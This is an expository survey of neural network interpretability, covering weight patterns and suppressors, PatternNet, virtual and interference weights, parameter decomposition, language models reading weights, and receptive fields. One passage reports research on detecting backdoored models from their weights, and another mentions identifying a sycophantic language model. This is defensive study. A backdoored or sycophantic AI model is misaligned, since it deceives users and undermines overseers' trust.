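A weight depends on the units of its input. If we record x₂ in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger and its weight shrinks from −1 to −0.1, but the output stays the same. To compare weights, researchers often standardise the inputs first by dividing each by its standard deviation. The suppressor still has a large weight after this. In the two-channel example, the weights for standardised inputs are 2.4 and −2.0.

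Correlation between inputs also affects the weights. If "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together, a text gets the same score whether their coefficients are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2). In a model with only these two words, the pattern is (1, 1) in all three cases.

Haufe and colleagues show that a model's weights are proportional to its pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) found that removing the correlations before training usually doesn't solve this problem in the two-channel case. Of the methods it analysed, only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

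Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we fit the two-channel model by minimising the mean squared error plus 4 times the sum of the squared weights. The best weights become (0.25, −0.125), so the suppressor's weight is still half as large as the first channel's. The pattern also gets worse, with its entries now in the ratio 2 to 1, because the output still contains some of the disturbance.

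A penalty that sets many weights to zero leaves fewer weights to inspect, but a suppressor may keep a nonzero weight because the model would predict less well without it. In the simulation, weights learned with such a penalty had a correlation of 0.65 with the true pattern. Haufe and colleagues still recommend regularisation when data are scarce, because a model that recovers the signal better also yields a better pattern.

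### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended the correction to deep networks by estimating a pattern for every unit. A unit's weights only need to cancel disturbances in inputs that switch its ReLU on, so the method computes a separate pattern for those inputs:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]))

Here y is the unit's sum before the ReLU, E is the average over all inputs, and E₊ is the average over inputs where y is positive.

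PatternNet runs the gradient's backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights and produces a picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by its pattern entry and produces a heatmap of contributions to the output. In the two-channel example with s = 1 and d = 5, the inputs are 6 and 5. Gradient times input gives 6 and −5, both of which include the disturbance, while PatternAttribution gives 1 and 0.

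Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and checked how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output, which it should do poorly if the estimate is good. Weights did fairly well in the first layer, where they resemble the patterns. That resemblance helps explain why first-layer filters look like the building blocks from sparse coding. In higher layers, weights were hardly better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better in all layers, although the researchers had derived them using the same criterion.

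In a deletion test that replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches with their average colour, PatternAttribution lowered the network's confidence much faster than the other methods. A version that used one pattern per unit for all inputs did worse than a version based on the weights, so treating active units separately was essential.

### Later tests of PatternNet

Wilming and colleagues tested explanations of linear classifiers on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the label. With a strong signal, PatternNet and PatternAttribution identified the important pixels almost perfectly, while LIME levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Raw weights, LIME and LRP highlighted pixels that contained only a disturbance and no signal.

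This definition of importance favours patterns, because it counts a suppressor as a false positive even though the model uses it. The research team also included developers of both the original correction and PatternNet. Another weakness was that the maps for single images closely matched the average map and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid Tetris-like shapes in noisy images and trained networks to classify them. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the task was linear but worse on most non-linear tasks, especially when the shapes moved and rotated. They did best of all the methods on one non-linear task, where both shapes appeared at fixed positions in every image. Their patterns come from averages over the training data, which suits signals that stay in one place.

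Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious problem. When they randomised the later layers of VGG-16, PatternAttribution's maps barely changed, apart from sometimes switching sign. Its maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were also nearly identical.

This happens because the backward pass multiplies many matrices together. If each matrix stretches one direction six times as much as any other, and these directions line up, five layers stretch it 7,776 times as much. The result then points in almost the same direction whatever signal starts at the output. In VGG-16, this ratio was above six for PatternNet's patterns in almost every layer. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may be what PatternNet should do, since its purpose is to recover the signal direction. But a map that is the same for every class can't explain why the network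 chose a particular class.

In *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018) applied PatternAttribution to text and judged its explanations meaningful but open to improvement. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduced PatternLocal to reduce the influence of suppressors where PatternNet had struggled. PatternLocal adapts the correction to the model's behaviour around a single input.

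## Can the weights of deeper layers be read?

First-layer weights form a picture because they multiply pixels. In deeper layers, weights multiply the activations of other units, and a single unit with a 5 by 5 kernel over 400 input channels has 10,000 of them. *Visualizing Weights* names three obstacles to making sense of these numbers:

- Hidden units have no obvious meaning, so the weight between two of them has none either.
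- Units that affect each other may be several layers apart.
- There are far too many weights to inspect one at a time.

Voss and colleagues propose a remedy for each, with examples from the image network InceptionV1.

### Labelling units and grouping weights

The weights from one input channel to one output channel form a small grid that is easy to display. Voss and colleagues make the grid meaningful by labelling both channels with feature visualisations, which are images optimised to excite a unit strongly. They compare a network to a compiled program and these labels to variable names.

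One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars. At each position in its kernel, the weights over all input channels form a vector, and Voss and colleagues made an image for each vector. The images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. A simplified car detector might have these weights:

| | Window channel | Wheel channel |
|---|---|---|
| Upper position | 1 | −1 |
| Lower position | −1 | 1 |

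A window above a wheel scores 2, and a wheel above a window scores −2. The weights therefore show how the parts must be arranged, which a list of the photographs that activate the unit most would not. However, a single image per position can't represent a position that responds to several unrelated things.

Voss and colleagues reduce the number of weights with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns. With three patterns, shown in red, green and blue, a whole kernel fits into one picture. With factorisation, they also found that six units that detect a border between fine and coarse texture are largely built from the same two patterns, one for fine detail and one for coarse.

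A pattern can also mix unrelated units. Each ReLU acts on a unit rather than a pattern, so it is harder to work out what the network does with the patterns afterwards.

### Multiplying layers together

We can connect units several layers apart by multiplying the weight matrices between them and ignoring the nonlinear functions. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. For example, one unit gets its strongest inputs from several detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The expanded weights, which go back one more layer, show that together these inputs detect a lack of colour in the centre.

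Expanded weights fail for a unit that detects a border between fine and coarse texture in either direction. In a simplified version, let l and r be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right:

a = ReLU(l − r)

b = ReLU(r − l)

border = a + b

The expanded weight for l is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and the weight for r is also 0, even though the unit responds to fine detail. It outputs 3 when l is 3 and r is 0, and also when l is 0 and r is 3. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real border detector in InceptionV1.

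The gradient for a particular image avoids the problem because only one of the two ReLUs is on. The gradient is (1, −1) when the fine detail is on the left and (−1, 1) when it is on the right. This is a saliency map for a hidden unit, so it explains the unit's response to only one image. Voss and colleagues suggest collecting such gradients over many images and grouping them into typical cases.

Researchers generally study the connections with the largest weights. They don't know how much of a network's behaviour depends on the many smaller weights.

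### Where an attention head attends and what it copies

In a transformer, attention heads and MLP layers (the ordinary layers of units that follow attention) add their outputs to a running vector at each position. Later layers read from this sum, so any two components can interact directly, even many layers apart. The "virtual weights" between them are the product of the matrix the earlier component uses to write to the running vector and the matrix the later one uses to read from it.

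Two matrix products describe an attention head. The head multiplies the vector x at the current position by a query matrix, and the vector y at each position it may draw on by a key matrix. Ignoring a constant factor, the attention score is the dot product of the results:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

The score depends only on the product W_Qᵀ W_K, so doubling every query weight and halving every key weight would change both matrices but none of the scores. Similarly, the product of the value and output matrices determines what the head copies from a position it attends to.

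Suppose an opening bracket has the vector (1, 0) and a letter has the vector (0, 1). The query-key product gives a score of 4 when a letter attends to an opening bracket, and 0 for all other pairs. In the text "( u", the letter places 0.98 of its attention on the bracket and 0.02 on itself. If the value-output product maps the bracket's vector to one that adds 3 to the logit for ")", the head raises that logit by about 2.9. We can read the 4 and the 3 from the weights alone, but the 0.98 also depends on the other tokens in the text.

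Many models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their tokens' positions, so the query-key product changes with the distance between two tokens.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

We can also relate a unit's weights to tokens. Multiplying its output weights by the model's final matrix shows how much the unit directly raises or lowers each token's logit. Multiplying its input weights by the embedding table shows which tokens directly activate it.

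Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used this to label units automatically, with a method called WeightLens. They applied it to transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large number of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. WeightLens works as follows:

1. Project the vector a feature reads onto the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with unusually large weights.
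2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each of these tokens, and keep only those that activate the feature.

After the third step, only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B had a description. Many of the others depend on context. One feature in Gemma, for example, responds to references to things the text has already mentioned, so no fixed list of tokens can describe it.

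When WeightLens produced a description, a language model generally judged it at least as clear as descriptions based on texts that activate the feature. But the feature was more likely to activate on text that the WeightLens description didn't cover.

### Large weights that only do harm

Some virtual weights have no useful function. A model usually represents more features than its running vector has entries, which is called superposition, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular to one another. This creates connections between unrelated features, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference weights.

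Suppose a model has to copy five features through a vector of two numbers. It can give them directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their directions. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, which the model needs, but also unwanted weights of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. That makes 20 unwanted weights in total. If only one feature is active at a time, a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes their effect, so training does little to eliminate them.

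In this example the useful weights are the largest. Olah and colleagues also trained a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a real transformer. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, including a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a running vector of 256 numbers. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and wrote out every virtual weight:

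| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 20.97 |
| Current token or position to feature | 20.97 |
| Feature to logit | 16.78 |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score, in four heads | 104.86 |
| Attended token or position to logit, in four heads | 83.89 |
| Attended token or position to feature, in four heads | 83.89 |

This adds up to about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

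The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model lower that logit.

Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight w that leads to a token's logit, this is approximately

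effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the token. When the source is active with s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much.

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and "utions" drops far down the list. The largest weights are sometimes helpful, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they lead to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters.

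Large weights can also cancel out, as in the border detector. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Attention adds a second set of position weights that almost exactly offsets them. The most important weights include negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from activating on those tokens.

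A large virtual weight is therefore only a possible part of a circuit. To find out whether it is useful, researchers have to remove it and measure the model's loss on real text. Unlike interference weights, the suppressor weights of a linear model improve its predictions.

### How many weights can go?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with those of lowest effectiveness. Removing 70% increased the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% increased the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first increased the loss far more.

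The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but this estimate ignores what happens when many weights are removed together. They suspect that even a better way of scoring weights would not make this model readable, and that a different set of features is needed.

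Measuring helpfulness for every weight is too expensive for large models. A cheaper option is to multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did this for three vision transformers, using transcoders whose features correspond to visual concepts such as wheels or windows. For each of 50 classes, they replaced the activations of the ten most important concepts with their averages and measured classification accuracy:

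| How the concepts were chosen | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| By weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| By how often they are active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| By weight times how often they are active together | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Combining the two measures identified the concepts that mattered most in all three models. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as independent of the input, but the circuits depend on which images are used to count how often concepts appear together. The test removes whole concepts, so it doesn't show that each connection between them is real.

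### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into parts that each do one job. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method looks for parts that meet four conditions:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any given input.
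- Removing any combination of the parts it doesn't need, fully or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

To keep the parts simple, the method uses rank-one matrices, which read a single direction from the input and write a single direction to the output. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3) is the sum of two such parts:

- One has rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), and reads only the first input.
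- The other has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), and reads only the second input.

For the input (1, 0), the part that reads the second input contributes nothing, so we can remove it without changing the output.

A helper network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each part by a number between its importance and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount. An earlier version, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), chose these numbers at random and was tested only on toy models. The new method also uses adversarial ablation, which searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

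This search finds parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded parts at once could miss them. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data by using a separate part for each training example. Such a decomposition could reproduce every output without reflecting how the model works, but its parts would interfere with one another when several were active at once.

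### What the parts show

The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Increasing the number of available parts eightfold hardly changed how many the method used, which suggests that it isn't splitting the model's mechanisms arbitrarily. The table shows the loss when the decomposed weights replace the original ones:

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
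| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| Less important parts scaled down at random | 2.84 |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and 2.99 after about 9%. A description that uses only the important parts therefore leaves out much of what the model learned later.

Many attention parts span several heads, so the query-key product of a single head can show only a fraction of a mechanism. For example, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduces this attention.

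Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes a bracket. After an opening angle bracket and the text "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP parts lowers this to 0.046. They found a circuit of 14 parts that worked with all other parts completely removed, but it failed when an adversarial search switched some of those parts back on. A circuit that withstood such a search needed 158 parts. The smaller circuit is easier to read, but it leaves out most of the computation.

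Even the full decomposition isn't very robust. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts still destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit random interference between parts that play no real role, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

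They also used the parts to edit the model. One part is active on the first character of emoticons, and they changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They call the task cherry-picked because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons.

### Training models with few weights

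Another approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero and then pruned them further to find the circuit for each task. The circuits were easier to understand, but the models were less capable than ordinary ones. Larger models had a better trade-off between capability and ease of understanding.

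Drori repeated this work and found that the small circuits can be unfaithful to what the sparse model computes. As with the 14-part bracket circuit, a pruned circuit's good performance doesn't show that the complete model works the same way. A faithful circuit would explain the sparse model, but Voss and colleagues considered it speculative to draw conclusions from sparse networks about ordinary ones.

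### Language models that read weights

Researchers can train a language model to read weights for them. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fed the weights of tiny transformers, each with about 2,000 parameters, into a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it to predict the tiny transformers' outputs.

The language model learned to multiply weights by activations, but not to chain several multiplications. When it had to compute a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, the same as a classifier that ignored the MLP weights. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99% when ordinary code handled the steps between multiplications.

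Kabra and colleagues then trained a language model to answer questions about unusual weights, and used the answers to detect backdoors, also called trojans, in which a hidden trigger makes a model produce a wrong output. The language model's training included no backdoored models. For a standard type of backdoor, it gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. Across four types of attack, the figure was 81%. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models. Reading every weight this way becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

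General-purpose language models can also read some weights without special training. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network had learned to play when given the network's weights and a description of what each input channel represented. GPT-6 Astra could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic from their weights alone, but it could when it was also allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

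Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as text and without tools. Claude correctly identified the CIFAR-10 photographs as the training data of one network. Ahmed then changed the order of that network's outputs. Claude still found the group of vehicle outputs, but it assumed the usual order and misnamed every pair of classes it interpreted, for example mistaking car and truck for deer and horse.

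Claude also described a network trained on satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog". Claude's calculations on individual layers were mostly accurate. For instance, it worked out that one network had been trained for only about three steps. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined correct local arithmetic with guesses based on familiar datasets.

Most of these tests were single runs, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) instead lets a language model write and run programs to analyse the weights. Ahmed proposes repeating the satellite test with such tools. If Claude then recognised the images, its earlier mistakes would be due to difficult arithmetic rather than an inability to understand weights.

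## How large is a unit's receptive field, in theory and in use?

A unit's theoretical receptive field contains every input that can affect it through the network's connections. Many of these inputs usually have almost no influence, and the rest form the unit's effective receptive field.

### Computing the theoretical field

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from a unit to the image. Let r(l) be the width of the field in layer l, k(l) the width of that layer's kernel, and s(l) its stride. Then

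r(l−1) = s(l) × r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

The first of the r(l) neighbouring units covers k(l) positions in the layer below, and each further unit adds s(l) more.

With three layers of 3 by 3 kernels and a stride of 1, the field's width starts at 1 for the unit itself and grows to 3, 5 and 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the upper two layers still give 3 and 5, but the last step gives 2 × 5 + 3 − 2 = 11 pixels. Dilation, which leaves gaps between a kernel's weights, also widens the field. A kernel of width 3 with a dilation of 4 spans 9 positions, so k is 9 in the formula.

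Skip connections create several paths from the image to a unit, and the path with the largest field normally determines the unit's theoretical receptive field. These fields grew as networks became deeper, from 195 pixels for a version of AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16 to 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. Both ResNet fields are wider than the usual input image, which is 224 pixels wide.

The same arithmetic gives the field's position. In VGG-16's final 7 by 7 grid, the middle unit's field runs from pixel 6 to pixel 217, both horizontally and vertically. The top left unit's field runs from −90 to 121, and the negative positions are padding that the network adds around the image.

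Each cell of a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16's last convolutional layer covers 16 by 16 pixels of the picture, but the units at that position have theoretical receptive fields of 196 by 196 pixels. A bright cell can therefore reflect evidence from an area 150 times as large as the cell.

### What the theoretical field proves

A pixel outside a unit's theoretical field cannot affect the unit. If a hospital's mark on an X-ray lies outside the field, for example, we know without an experiment that the unit isn't responding to it. This holds only if the calculation of the field includes every layer, because a single layer that averages over the whole grid extends the field to the whole image.

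*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Glaszner and Zach, 2025) shows the effect of this limit in networks that generate medical scans of 320 by 320 pixels. Networks with receptive fields of 49 or 143 pixels produced realistic detail in patches of about that size but got the overall structure wrong. Networks with fields of 331 pixels or more got it right. The field has to be about 640 pixels wide for every pixel to affect every other, because it extends only half its width to each side of a unit.

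Even the network with the smallest field placed the knee correctly in knee scans. Glaszner and Zach attribute this to the zeros the network adds around the image, which mark where the edges are. So a unit can get information about its position from padding as well as from pixels.

A pixel can be inside a unit's theoretical receptive field and still have no effect on the unit, like the zero-weight pixel in the four-pixel linear classifier. The theoretical field also doesn't show which patterns activate the unit.

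### Why influence concentrates in the centre

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the effective field with the same backward pass that produces a gradient saliency map. They set the starting gradient to 1 at the central unit of the output grid and 0 at every other unit, then averaged the resulting maps over many runs.

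Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths connect them to the unit. In one dimension, with three layers of kernels of width 3, the number of paths from each of the seven pixels is

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

Each path takes a step of −1, 0 or 1 at each layer, and the pixel it reaches is the sum of the steps. The sum of many independent steps has a roughly normal (Gaussian) distribution, so influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape. If all weights are equal, the standard deviation for n layers with kernels of width k is

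σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

For 20 layers of 3 by 3 kernels, σ is about 3.7 pixels, while the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. The central 15 by 15 pixels cover 13% of the theoretical field but account for about 92% of the paths. With 80 layers, the theoretical width would roughly quadruple to 161 pixels, but σ would only double to 7.3. The effective field grows with the square root of depth, so its share of the theoretical field shrinks as layers are added.

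With random weights, the gradients average to zero, but their variance follows the same bell shape. In simulated networks, the width of the effective receptive field grew as depth to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

*Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (Donier, 2019) derives the same growth by tracking how a model divides its capacity, measured in independent parameters, among its inputs. Each unit passes its capacity down in proportion to the squares of its weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.8 pass on 36% and 64%. Over many layers with skip connections, capacity spreads like heat through a metal bar. The derivation assumes an extreme kind of nonlinear function that makes units' outputs effectively independent, and ReLUs do this only partly.

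### Effective fields after training

Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide to label every pixel in street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training. They also trained a network with a theoretical field of 74 pixels on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Even after training, its effective field did not fill the image.

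Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured trained ResNets by fitting a bell curve to the average positive gradient at each pixel. The table gives its horizontal standard deviation:

| Network | Theoretical width (pixels) | Effective field, σ (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 | 73.3% |
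| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 | 78.3% |

The effective field did not grow from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, contrary to the square-root rule. Skip connections are a likely reason, since Luo and colleagues had found that they make effective fields smaller. The theoretical widths differ from those of Araujo and colleagues because the two teams used different network implementations.

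Araujo and colleagues observed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the theoretical receptive field's width, and conjectured that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. In the table, ResNet-34 has the largest effective field but the second-lowest accuracy, so effective field size is a poor guide to accuracy. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because every network in the table has a theoretical field wider than the image.

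Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels within the receptive fields. When a kernel of width 3 moves in steps of 2, every second pixel falls under two kernel positions and the others under only one. The pattern also appeared in the average gradient of the network's output, so a checkerboard in a saliency map may come from the architecture rather than the photograph. Kernels of even width removed the checkerboard, but they lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs while making the networks better at detecting small disturbances in an image.

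### Measuring the field by covering pixels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured fields by occlusion instead of gradients:

1. From 200,000 images, choose those that activate the unit most.
2. Cover each image with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and record how much the unit's activation changes.
3. Shift the resulting maps so that the unit's position is in the centre, and average them.

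They compared two networks with the same design, one trained to recognise scenes and one to recognise objects. These are the average widths in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scenes | Measured, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
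| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The gap between the theoretical and measured fields widens with depth, as expected from the path-counting argument. In the last layer, the measured field covered about 14% of the theoretical area. Units in the same layer have the same theoretical field size, but in the last layer their measured widths varied by about 20 pixels around the average.

The two approaches measure different things, because Zhou and colleagues used only images that strongly activate the unit, while Luo and colleagues averaged over inputs without selecting for activation. The occluder limits precision, since an 11-pixel patch can affect a unit even if only the patch's edge touches the field. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) uses an occluder that fades each spot into the average brightness around it, so it adds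 no sharp edges.

### Large kernels and vision transformers

A few large kernels widen the effective field more than many small ones. One kernel of width 31 and a stack of 15 kernels of width 3 both have a theoretical width of 31 pixels. With equal weights, however, the effective field has a standard deviation of 8.9 pixels for the large kernel and 3.2 for the stack.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, tested this with RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31 pixels wide. They measured how much of a 1,024-pixel-wide image a central square must cover to contain a given share of all pixels' influence on the central unit:

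| Network | Area holding 50% of the influence | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

Increasing RepLKNet's kernel size from 3 to as much as 31 raised its ImageNet accuracy by 0.96 points and its score for labelling every pixel in a scene by 3.12 points. Ding and colleagues think the wider receptive field helps because labelling a pixel often requires context. But they also found that large kernels make a network rely more on shape than texture, which could explain part of the gain.

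Kernel size alone doesn't determine the effective field. *CAM Back Again* (2024) found that SLaK, a network with kernels of width 51, often had a smaller effective field than RepLKNet with kernels of width 31. SLaK builds each large kernel from a tall, narrow rectangle and a short, wide one, so its effective field is shaped like a cross.

In a standard vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the effective receptive fields of vision transformers and ResNets. The ResNets' fields grew gradually from layer to layer, while the transformers' fields were already larger in the early layers and became much more global about halfway through the network.

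Each transformer unit also depended strongly on its own patch, mainly because of skip connections. The dependence was far weaker when the researchers took the gradient before the skip connection rejoined.

A transformer partly learns how widely to attend. In transformers trained on 300 million images, some heads in the early layers attended to nearby patches and others attended across the image. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, which is much smaller, did not learn to attend locally in those layers and were less accurate. Raghu and colleagues suggest that local information is important early in the network, and convolutional networks get it by design.

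Two later comparisons also suggest that training affects the size of the effective field. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) found that a larger transformer had a wider effective field than a smaller one, but only after training. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), fields grew from layer to layer in transformers trained on simulated waves of retinal activity, but hardly grew in untrained ones.

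### BagNets

A small theoretical field can make a network easier to explain. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels. This limited the field of the top convolutional units to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. In these networks, called BagNets, a linear classifier gives each patch a score for every class, and the image's score for a class is the average over all patches.

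Each patch's score depends only on what is inside the patch. The network computes the map of these scores as a step toward its output, so unlike a saliency map, it needs no separate test of whether it shows how the patches' contributions add up.

With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for the original ResNet-50.

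The votes explain some odd results. Patches showing fingers against a greenish background counted as strong evidence for "tench", a large fish, because people in the training photographs often hold the fish up. The network labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces in it looked like a green apple. The votes don't explain how the network scores a patch, which still takes many nonlinear layers.

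BagNets also ignore how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

Masking image patches one at a time and then all together tests whether standard networks also add up local evidence. For a BagNet, the separate drops in the class score add up to the joint drop if the patches are far enough apart. In the two-dog example, the separate drops don't add up to the joint drop, because either dog alone is enough. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for patches more than 30 pixels apart, although its theoretical receptive field is 212 pixels wide. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant patches, so adding up local evidence describes them less well.

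### How far back a text model can reach

In a language model with full attention, the computation at each token can use every earlier token from the first layer on. The theoretical receptive field therefore includes all the preceding text and excludes only later tokens.

Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to the last W tokens, including itself, which saves computation on long texts. Stacking layers enlarges the receptive field, as in a convolutional network with kernels of width W and a stride of 1. After L layers, the theoretical field is L × (W − 1) + 1 tokens. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the method with a window of three tokens and two layers, which gives a field of five tokens.

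Mistral 7B has 32 layers, each with a window of 4,096 tokens, so its theoretical receptive field is about 131,000 tokens. This is the farthest that information could travel, although ZeroEntropy's *Sliding-Window Attention* calls it the effective receptive field. The page also warns that distant information has to survive many rounds of mixing.

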